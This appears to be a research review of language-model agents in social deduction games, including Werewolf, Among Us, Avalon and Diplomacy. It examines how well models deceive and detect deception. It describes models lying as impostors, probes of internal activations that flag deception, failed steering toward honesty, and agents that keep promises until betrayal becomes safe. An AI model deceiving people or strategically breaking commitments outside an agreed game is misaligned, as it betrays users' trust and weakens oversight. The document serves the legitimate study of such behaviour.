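The history made Gemini much more trusting but hardly any better at telling lies from truth. Clay and colleagues note that it became worse at identifying deceptive messages. They also found it hard to label the messages accurately themselves, so a low score doesn't show that Gemini is worse than people at detecting lies.

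### Voting records

Players reveal a lot through their votes and other public actions. GRAIL still won most of its Avalon games when the chat had no effect on its beliefs. As an example of good reasoning by the Gemini models, Kelly said they noticed when a player's votes didn't match their public claims. This is useful, but a program could do much of it by comparing a list of votes with a list of claims.

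Skill at finding the hidden player may not be what wins these games. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu analyzed 90,720 games in which three players shared a secret word and a fourth, the impostor, had a related one. The players described their words and then voted on who the impostor was. A player's position in the network of votes best explained its influence, with a correlation of about 0.87. Models that were better at identifying the impostor also tended to win more, but that correlation of 0.61 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because two measures based on the same votes will probably be related.

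*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes voting well from knowing who the opponents are. The researchers collected more than 80 games of Werewolf from *Panda Kill*, a television program with skilled human players. At decisive moments, they gave language models the information public at that point and compared the models' choices with those of the winning side's most valuable player.

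One part of the test consisted of multiple-choice questions about what to say or conclude, each with nine options. Another asked the models whom they would vote out, and a third asked which players were on the opposing side. The table shows five of the 15 models:

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Same vote as the winning player | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
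| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 voted with the winning player far more often than GPT-5-nano did, but it was worse at identifying opponents. A model can therefore vote well without reliably identifying who is on which side, perhaps by following the other players.

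On the multiple-choice questions, all five models beat the chance baseline of 11%. GPT-5-nano scored nearly three times that baseline, although Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random. The models did best at choosing persuasive statements, where GPT-5 scored 79.5%. GPT-5 scored only about 52% each on inferring roles, reasoning about deception, and weighing what would happen if a player acted differently. These models seem to be better at recognizing what sounds convincing than at working out what is going on in the game.

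These scores measure agreement with one successful player, who may have had other good options. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate the questions and wrong answers, which people then checked.

To test whether the models were being talked into bad decisions, Song and colleagues also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries and left the public evidence unchanged. The combined score for votes and opponents rose by almost 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed for the strongest models, and fell for GPT-5-nano. The two models that gained did about 5% worse on the multiple-choice questions. The original speeches apparently gave these two models useful information but also made it harder for them to choose well.

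### Memorized strategies

A player can also do well by following a rule that ignores what the other players think. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) gives an example from *The Traitors*, a television version of Werewolf. The innocent players have almost no information, so random votes would be as good as any others if the traitors couldn't coordinate their own votes and hide among the random ones. The innocent players' best response is for everyone to vote for the person on their left. Each player then receives one vote, and a traitor who votes differently stands out. An agent could learn to follow this rule perfectly without knowing anything about the other players.

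Training can produce habits that work only against familiar opponents. One MindGames team found that its agents had become too specialized in particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and had learned to always betray the other player in the prisoner's dilemma.

One way to check for memorized strategies is to test an agent on games it never trained on. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three social games. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81% in those games, and from 39% to 54% in three others. Some of the improvement carried over to the new games, but most of it appears to have been specific to the training games. The part that carried over might be better reasoning about other players, or it might be habits that help in any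 game of this kind, such as following the rules and keeping track of votes.

### A player who wants to look guilty

Mittal's experiment gives one player in Werewolf a new goal and keeps the rest of the game familiar. This player, the Jester, wins only if the other players vote them out, which ends the game and makes everyone else lose. The Jester loses by surviving to the end or being killed by the werewolves at night. A player who seems suspicious might now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should exile, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone.

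The games had ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the seer, who would have given the villagers a reliable way to identify werewolves. In each game, one model played every role. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, ten of them with a Jester who could read lessons that the model had written after earlier games. Over the 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%.

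The werewolves' votes are the most revealing result. A werewolf knows who the other werewolf is, so any other player who looks guilty must be either a wrongly accused innocent or the Jester. Exiling an innocent player helps the werewolves, but exiling the Jester loses them the game. Their prompts included a warning not to exile someone just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester. Yet werewolves played by GPT-4.1 helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, compared with 30% to 40% for Llama and 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

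GPT-4.1 could handle the ordinary game. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, the villagers won all 11 games, versus 35% of comparable games with a Jester. Voting out the most suspicious player was a good rule without a Jester, but GPT-4.1 kept following it when the Jester's goal made it dangerous. In a larger run that shuffled which player name got which role, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 93% of games where the Jester could use the lessons, so they were not just reacting to a particular name.

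The villagers' losses are harder to interpret. If the Jester imitates a werewolf perfectly, the villagers face three equally suspicious players, two of whom are werewolves. Exiling one of them at random would remove a werewolf two times out of three, so a villager could understand everyone's goals, vote this way and still often lose. Mittal also counts the werewolves' night kills of the Jester as self-sabotage, but these could be sensible moves, because each uses up a kill but removes a player who might otherwise beat them.

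Mittal then asked whether the werewolves had recognized the Jester and misplayed, or had failed to recognize them. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 games and guessed each player's role. It labeled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time, which Mittal considers no better than chance because there are four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts separates a Jester from a werewolf.

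That conclusion is too strong because the roles are not equally common. A judge who knew that one player in ten was the Jester, and guessed in that proportion, would label the Jester correctly only about 10% of the time. The transcripts may therefore contain some evidence of who the Jester was, and a better judge might find more. But the werewolves only needed to see that exiling a suspicious player outside their own team was risky, and they could see that without being sure who the Jester was.

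The lessons provide some evidence of better reasoning. With them, DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate as the Jester rose from 30% to 70% and Llama's from 40% to 60%, but each condition had only ten games, so these gains could be chance. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 70% to 60% in the main experiment but rose from 63% to 93% in the larger run. About 15% of DeepSeek's lessons dealt with the trade-off between looking like a werewolf and not looking like a villager, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. One was to vote against someone other than the main suspect in order to seem like a werewolf, but only once the main suspect was gone. Writing such a lesson requires some account of how other players interpret a vote.

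Mittal tested no models newer than these three, so we can't infer from the results how current ones would do. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, which is similar to Werewolf but more complicated. Patel saw evil teams carry out coordinated bluffs and good teams expose them by reasoning together, but also found limits in the models' long-term strategy. These findings suggest that current models play better than Mittal's results would imply. Researchers would still need to run the Jester test on them, because only a controlled change in one player's goal shows whether the others respond to it.

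### Predicting a player and adapting to one

GPT-4.1's werewolves had the relevant rule in their prompt but did not act on it. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests of theory of mind in language models cannot detect this kind of failure. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own play to them. The paper argues that we can't assume a language model that predicts others' behavior will use those predictions when deciding what to do, as we usually assume people will.

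Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is always paper. Riemer and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, then measured regret:

regret = reward from the best possible play − reward the model actually earned

Paper earns 1 point per round against rock, while choosing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, for a regret of 1 per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's next move and calculated the regret they would have had if they had acted on those predictions:

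| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B predicted nearly every move its opponent made in rock-paper-scissors but still played about as well as someone choosing at random. Random play is the equilibrium strategy and protects a player against any opponent, but it misses easy wins against one this predictable. A program that only counted past moves and learned from its rewards did far better than any of the language models.

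The test used separate prompts for predicting and playing, so the models chose their moves without access to their own predictions. Agents that write down their beliefs before acting may do better. But Gao and colleagues found a similar gap in Werewolf, where agents often failed to act on a table of role probabilities in their prompt. The models in the rock-paper-scissors table date from 2023, and Riemer and colleagues found that the later Llama-3 did better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the failure to act on predictions the "knowing-doing gap", and the benchmark *EnactToM* (2026) is designed to test functional theory of mind.

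One could reply to all these doubts that if adapting is what counts, it doesn't matter how an agent does it. A negotiating agent that responds well to each partner is useful whether it represents their beliefs or relies on another pattern that works equally well. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define theory of mind by what an agent can do and point out that an agent can in principle play optimally without an explicit model of the other players.

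This is a good reply if the agent will keep meeting the kinds of players it has already handled well. It is weaker if the agent meets a new kind of player, because continued success then depends on how the agent makes its guesses. An agent that votes out whoever looks most suspicious and one that considers what each player wants may have identical records until they play with a Jester, who wins by being voted out.

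Riemer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much a game demands adaptation. They take the best strategy against one opponent, use it against another drawn at random, and calculate the average regret. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents who each repeat a single move, always playing paper has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, which averages 1 per round. If one strategy is best against every opponent, the average is 0, and even a perfect score would be no evidence that the agent had adapted to anyone.

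## How well do language-model agents deceive?

Language-model agents on the hidden side often win, but it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from deception. A werewolf can also survive because it was lucky, stayed quiet, or faced villagers who reasoned badly.

### Measuring deception

Suppose Dana is a werewolf and truthfully points out that Ben switched his vote at the last moment. The village exiles Ben, who is innocent, and the werewolves later win. Researchers could measure Dana's deception in at least four ways, all of them incomplete.

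The simplest way to measure deception is to count wins in the deceiver's role. Dana's win in this game counts, but it would also have counted if she had said nothing and the villagers had turned against Ben for their own reasons.

Researchers can also show the transcript to an observer and check whether the observer picks out Dana. If not, Dana may have hidden well, Ben may have sounded guilty, or the observer may have been bad at the task.

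A third method is to label each statement as honest or deceptive. Dana's remark about Ben was true but meant to mislead, so a label based only on truth would miss the deception. Labeling misleading truths as deceptive requires judging the speaker's intent, which people often disagree about.

Finally, many agents write private reasoning before they speak, and researchers can compare it with the public message. If Dana accuses Ben after noting privately that he is innocent but his vote looks odd, she clearly intends to deceive. This method misses any deception that the model doesn't write down, but it can reveal that an apparent tactic was a mistake. While preparing their Mafia games, Kao and colleagues read one mafia agent's notes and found that it was choosing a night-time victim as if it were still voting in the daytime.

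### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao and colleagues used their GPT-4-Turbo detector to compare the 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each transcript ran to the end of a given day and left out the roles of eliminated players.

The detector found at least one mafia member in 58.6% of the human transcripts, compared with 52.3% of the model ones. It found both in 12.6% and 8.1%. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models are better than people at this kind of deception. The day-by-day results for finding at least one mafia member are less clear:

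| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |

The samples are too small to support the conclusion. The totals count each game up to four times, once for each day. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The order reverses on day four, but too few games lasted that long for this to mean much. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so random guessing would have found a mafia member 40.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% in the model games. This difference accounts for about 2.5 of the 6.4 percentage points between the two totals.

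The transcripts also differ greatly in length. Model turns averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for human turns. The models also sent more messages, so a typical model game ran to about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 for a typical human game. Kao and colleagues argue that the long transcripts didn't overwhelm the detector, because it did better as it read more days. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the length made the conversation harder to follow.

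A detection rate can also be low because innocent players seem suspicious. In one game, the detector labeled a bystander called Ronny as mafia, partly because he suggested that other players were steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues take this as a sign that the mafia agents were good at acting like bystanders, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o's bystanders sound like mafia. The detector was also a language model from the same company as the players, so what it flags as suspicious may differ from what a person would. Having people judge the same games, with all messages cut to a similar length, would help separate these explanations.

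### Labeling each statement

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored the production and detection of deception separately. Its Werewolf games had the same eight roles as Werewolf Arena. After each statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. The other players independently judged the same statement, and a judgment counted as correct when it matched the speaker's own label.

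The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The werewolves' rate of deception is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Agarwal and colleagues report a headline rate of 31% of werewolf turns, but in their breakdown by role, werewolves labeled 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. That breakdown covers 324 statements, from about ten games, while the full study analyzed more than 7,000.

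In the same breakdown, ordinary villagers labeled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves, even though villagers have little reason to lie. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often reported hedging or cautious omissions. If holding back a half-formed suspicion counts as deception, the label is a poor measure of who is trying to mislead whom.

This also affects the detection scores. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed about 72% of the time, but random accusations would have done as well because speakers had labeled about 72% of the judged statements as deceptive. In Agarwal and colleagues' detailed counts, listeners did slightly better than chance, flagging 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those they called honest. Listeners were right 57% of the time overall, while a listener who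 called everything deceptive would have been right 72% of the time. The doctor, who is on the villagers' side, attracted more suspicion than the werewolves did.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that, on average, 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission and 40.1% flagged a fabrication, though there were only 28 fabrications. Yet they conclude the opposite, that listeners tend to miss omissions and catch outright fabrications.

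In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) used an outside judge instead of the speakers' own labels. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Crewmates move around a spaceship completing tasks while impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject.

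Google's Gemini sorted the deceptive statements by type. About 91% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk), 2% were false statements, and fewer than 1% were concealment. None of the types predicted whether the impostors won. One example of equivocation was "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A crewmate could honestly say the same thing, so the category is hard to apply. Two people who labeled a sample of 50 statements agreed on 73% of them.

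Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and suggest that impostors become evasive under pressure. But every ejection follows a meeting, so those games probably contained more talk of every kind. The preference for vagueness may also be specific to Llama 3.2. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), the earlier study *Hoodwinked* found that stronger models deceived more effectively, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion rather than because they acted differently.

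Newer models still leave traces of their role in what they say. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analyzed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. They compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because a seer who reports an inspection talks differently from a player with nothing to report. Given a single statement, five language models correctly identified the speaker's side 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

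Some of the apparent tells rested on weak evidence. Almost all of the apparent difference in werewolves' use of emotional language came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence", which is a comment on the evidence and doesn't necessarily express emotion. But three people who rated 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles did find the werewolves more emotional and more inclined to overexplain themselves.

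Cui and colleagues then took 200 moments from these games and had six models write a speech for each, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to talk like a villager. The public situation was identical, but the werewolf versions expressed certainty slightly more often, with roughly one extra expression per 600 words. In this respect, the models imitated villagers closely but not perfectly. The researchers emphasize that these results don't show that any particular statement was a lie, since werewolves can tell the truth and villagers can be wrong.

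### How models do as werewolves

Tournaments let researchers compare models in the same role, but the best-known ones are small. In Werewolf Arena, Bailis and colleagues had each pair of models from the same company play ten games, with each model playing the werewolves in five. The two companies' best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played ten games against each other. Gemini did better overall, especially as the villagers.

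In the transcripts, GPT-4's werewolves spoke an average of 3.1 times per round, compared with 1.8 for Gemini's. They favored long, indirect remarks that sounded cooperative, such as wondering aloud whether someone had felt cornered by another player. Gemini's villagers found this wordiness suspicious. A style that works among copies of one model may therefore give a werewolf away to another model, although ten games are too few to establish this.

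Bailis and colleagues also collected practice votes, which did not affect the game, after every statement. These votes come closer to measuring deception than wins do, because they show which players each message swayed. In one debate, the seer exposed a werewolf called Derek, who then invented a role for himself and accused someone else. His defense made one undecided villager more suspicious of him, but the doctor kept suspecting the seer until another player supported her.

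In a later tournament, the French start-up Foaster.ai ran 210 six-player games of Werewolf among seven models, with two werewolves in each game. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. As a werewolf, it had a "manipulation" rate of 93% on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% to 44%, and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. Foaster says these rates fell because deception gets harder as information accumulates.

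The seven models played 210 games, about 60 each, and GPT-5 won about 58 of its games. Chance can't explain that record, but the gap in manipulation rates may overstate GPT-5's advantage, because every other model played against GPT-5, while GPT-5 played only the six weaker models. The test also came from a single start-up, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 was the best werewolf in that group, but weaker evidence of how well it would deceive equally strong players.

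### Do models deceive better than they detect?

The main evidence that they do comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*. They built a test environment based on the game and ran 2,054 games among 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each. Every model received a "deception Elo" for its results as an impostor and a "detection Elo" for its results as a crewmate. Both started at 1,500. An impostor's expected chance of winning was

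E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

where I is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changed by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 should win 64% of the time, so a win adds about 12 points and a loss costs about 20.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were unusually good impostors, but as crewmates they were about as good as smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detecting it. They compared each model with the average for each role, so a general advantage for impostors can't explain the pattern.

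Team sizes might partly explain why the models' detection ratings are closer together than their deception ratings. A model is one of two impostors but only one of five crewmates, so it has less influence on the result as a crewmate. Detection ratings would then stay close together even if the models differed as much in their ability to detect as in their ability to deceive. The ratings also reflect more than deception and detection, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by surviving until time runs out.

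Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure deception without relying on wins. In more than 8,700 games of Among Us, players reported before and after each meeting how likely they thought each other player was to be an impostor. An impostor's score was

deceptive efficacy = average suspicion before the meeting − average suspicion after it

with the averages taken over the crewmates. If three crewmates put the chance that Dana is an impostor at 20%, 30% and 40% before a meeting, and at 30%, 50% and 40% after it, her score is 0.30 − 0.40, or −0.10.

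The study included 21 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. When one model played every role, all 21 had negative average scores, meaning that suspicion of the impostors rose during meetings. More capable models were better at detecting impostors but no better at lowering suspicion of themselves, the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings suggest. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how accurately it identified impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated weakly with its deceptive efficacy (0.22) and somewhat more strongly with a measure combining survival and progress toward its goal (0.47).

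This is a good reason not to treat impostor wins as a measure of deception. But Mirakhor's design made deception unusually hard. The software compared players' claims about where they had been with its own records, and it could mark a claim as a detected lie in the listeners' prompts, which is help that no human group has. The software also helped the impostors. It gave them an alibi and a choice of lies, and rejected statements in which they incriminated themselves, so the models weren't inventing their deceptions unaided. A negative score also doesn't prove that an impostor's words backfired, because the crewmates were hearing one another's evidence too, and a silent impostor might have ended the meeting under even more suspicion.

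Models may seem better at deceiving than at detecting deception partly because the deceivers know more. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, the werewolves know everyone's side from the start. A villager with no evidence who picks at random from the other seven players will be wrong 71% of the time, even if the werewolves say nothing. The villagers must also agree on the right suspect, and any failure to do so helps the werewolves.

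This advantage can be very large. When Bailis and colleagues simulated games without communication, the werewolves won 98.8% of them without deceiving anyone. WOLF also required a majority to exile a player, and its werewolves won 70% of their games. If the simulation is a fair baseline, the werewolves in WOLF did worse with conversation than they would have without it, so their win rate is not evidence that they were good at deceiving.

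The advantage also varies widely with the setup. In Werewolf Arena, where each model played five games against itself, the villagers won two or three games for all but one model. Impostors won most of Milkowski and Weninger's games of Among Us, but in *Among Them* (2025), crewmates won 60.6% of 640 games. In that study, GPT-4o's impostors spent 76% of their rounds pretending to do tasks, and many of their games ran out of time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's impostors were more successful and spent only 28% of their rounds pretending.

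Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized that deception "scales more quickly than detection". Testing this would require comparing weaker and stronger models in each role against the same opponents, and WOLF reports no such comparison. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did compare models, but by wins, and Mirakhor's more direct measure gave the opposite result. The evidence so far does not show that models are generally better at deceiving than at detecting.

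### What probes of the model's internal activity detected

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether deception can be detected in the model's internal computations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, used here as a score for how likely the model is to be deceptive. The researchers took 5,120 activations from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4 and trained probes on material unrelated to the game. In one set of examples, the model answered factual questions after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

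The probes were then applied to games of Among Us. The best-known score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. One probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which here includes misleading actions and true but misleading statements. Probes still worked well when given only the public statement, without the private reasoning.

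These scores are far higher than those of the players in WOLF, but a probe has an easier task. It reads the activations of a model whose prompt states that model's role, while the other players see only what the model says. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for lying and deception, and its deception label almost coincided with being an impostor. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing the impostor role rather than deception, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge.

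There is some evidence that the probes detect more than false statements. They did not flag wrong answers to ordinary factual questions when no instruction mentioned honesty. The researchers suggest that the model was still trying to be truthful in those cases, so a probe trained on intentional dishonesty had no dishonesty to detect.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to distinguish lying from being an impostor. It labels each example from Among Us by the player's side and by whether the statement was false, given what the player knew. Ordinary games included honest impostors, but crewmates rarely lied. *Telling FIBS* therefore had the same models replay a situation with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood, which produced 1,616 examples of lying crewmates. A probe that only recognizes impostors would fail on these examples. But because the models were told to lie, a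 probe that succeeds on them might still miss lies that a model chooses to tell.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found that detecting deception did not give them a way to stop it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find a feature in Llama 3.3 related to promoting honesty. This feature distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. But when they changed the strength of such features to try to make impostors more honest, small changes had no visible effect and large ones made the model hallucinate.

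### Lying because the game rewards it

Among Us requires impostors to lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their agents only the rules, without examples of deception or instructions to deceive, and the agents produced their own alibis and accusations. This shows that the models could recognize when deception would serve an assigned goal and carry it out. Their training data probably included text about Among Us, so they may have already learned how impostors are supposed to behave.

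A tendency to lie is different from skill at deception. It would mean that a model deceives people when its instructions don't call for deception, or when they call for honesty. The dispute over CICERO was about this tendency, since its designers wanted it to be honest about its plans. In Werewolf or Among Us, everyone has agreed to a game in which some players will lie, so a high rate of lying by werewolves is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a user.

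The crewmates' behavior provides some evidence about the models' tendency to lie. Crewmates almost never lied in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, according to GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and they also rarely lied in *Telling FIBS*. The models that lied as impostors were therefore not lying indiscriminately. But a crewmate usually gains nothing from lying, so an agent that lies whenever lying is to its advantage would behave the same way.

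Golechha and Garriga-Alonso defend the game as a stand-in for real situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goals. The game is a reasonable test of an agent's ability to deceive. To measure its tendency to deceive, researchers would have to give it an honest but less advantageous way to succeed, avoid mentioning deception, and count how often it lies.

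## Can these agents build trust and keep it?

Trusting another player means relying on them when they could gain by letting you down. Players have little reason to do this in a single round of Diplomacy, because an ally who would do better by attacking can still promise peace. Trust makes more sense when players who break promises suffer for it later.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that betraying an ally gains a player 3 points now. The victim then stops cooperating, which costs the betrayer 1 point in every later round. After each round, the game continues with probability p. There is a chance p of one more round, p² of a second, and so on, so the expected loss is

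p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

Honesty is the better choice when the betrayer's expected loss exceeds 3 points, which happens when p is above 0.75. The expected loss is 1 point at p = 0.5 and 9 points at p = 0.9.

Reputation and punishment help by increasing what a betrayer loses in each later round. If betrayal gains g now and loses c in each later round, honesty is the better choice once p, the chance of another round, exceeds g / (g + c). Suppose g is 3 and the victim warns two other players, who also stop cooperating. The loss per round rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. People seem to do this without calculation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) notes that those who expect to meet again often develop implicit systems of punishment and reward. But such systems work only if players notice a betrayal, remember who committed it and are willing to respond.

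A known ending undermines all of this. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so nobody should keep a promise then. Players in the round before therefore have no future cooperation to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies this argument to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns a higher score within a round. If players don't know when the game will end and think it likely enough to continue, cooperating with those who cooperate can be an equilibrium. Diplomacy falls between these cases, because most games have no fixed last turn but players can often see the end coming. A victim with few units left also can't punish anyone.

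### How people betray each other

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 249 online Diplomacy games between people. The researchers counted two players as friends if the pair had repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons (a game year has two). They counted a friendship as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts. They matched each betrayed friendship with a similar one that did not end in betrayal, and used only messages from before the last friendly act, while the victim was still helping the betrayer.

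Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. As the betrayal approached, they became even more positive but less polite. The victims became more polite and made more requests.

These signs are weak. A program that used them to tell friendships that would end in betrayal from those that would last was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for chance. Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims had also failed to see the betrayal coming, but this follows from how they selected the cases, because a player who spotted a plot and attacked first would appear in the data as the betrayer.

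The longer a friendship had lasted, the less likely it was to break up. The chance was 35% after two seasons and 23% after ten or more. This may be because trust grows with time, or because unreliable pairs break up early.

People also struggle to spot individual lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) cites Peskov and colleagues (2020), among others, for the view that skilled Diplomacy players learn to recognize offers that sound too good to be true, while typical players often don't. People in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games missed most of the lies other people told them. If lies are this hard to detect, a player's best protection may be to ask what an ally would gain by lying.

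### What happens when agents punish betrayal

In 2022, Kramár and colleagues tested punishment among Diplomacy agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in the other, they could agree on their exact moves. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as silent agents with the same underlying strategy.

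The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated type expected its partner to keep the agreement and chose the best move given that. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. Some agents refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one with them, which shrank the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, called sanctioning agents, went further and spent the rest of the game trying to maximize

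own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

A cleverer deviator could still gain a slight advantage by waiting for the right time to break a contract. The researchers tuned one against six sanctioning agents so that it kept every contract until the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It honored 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. In the no-attack version, it first broke a contract at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke one.

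This deviator kept almost all of its promises despite having no commitment to honesty. A low rate of broken promises, such as CICERO's, is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave once betrayal becomes safe.

A sanctioning agent reduces its own chances in the game when it punishes a deviator, so it has a reason to stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, and might become less cooperative if its members kept learning. They suggested that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

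### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied GPT-5.1 agents that remembered one another across repeated games of Avalon. In the main experiment, the same five agents played 50 games, with new roles each time. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on how the others had played. They could consult these notes in later games.

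The agents did use their memories. Ellawela found 105 remarks about earlier games in their discussions, such as a preference for a pair who usually played conservatively at the start. Their notes also described the same player differently depending on the player's side:

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
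| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

Ellawela concludes that the agents learned to recognize how each player behaves as an ally and as an enemy. The notes are weak evidence for this because the agents wrote them after learning the players' roles. An agent that has just learned that Bob was evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, however he played. The evidence would be stronger if agents described the players before learning the roles, or predicted how Bob would act the next time he was evil.

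Players with better reputations went on more missions. Ellawela counted favorable words such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two players with the most favorable words went on 46% more approved missions than the two with the fewest. The gap was 38% when the times players chose themselves were excluded.

However, it is unclear what these reputations reflected. All five agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so Alice was no more trustworthy by nature than Eve. She may have drawn good roles more often early on, or received a few kind notes that influenced later ones. Her reputation also couldn't help the others tell which side she was on in a new game, because roles were assigned at random. The agents partly realized this. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

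Memory may still have helped the good side. In a separate set of games with five to ten players, the evil team won 40 of 60 when agents had memories and 48 of 60 when they didn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

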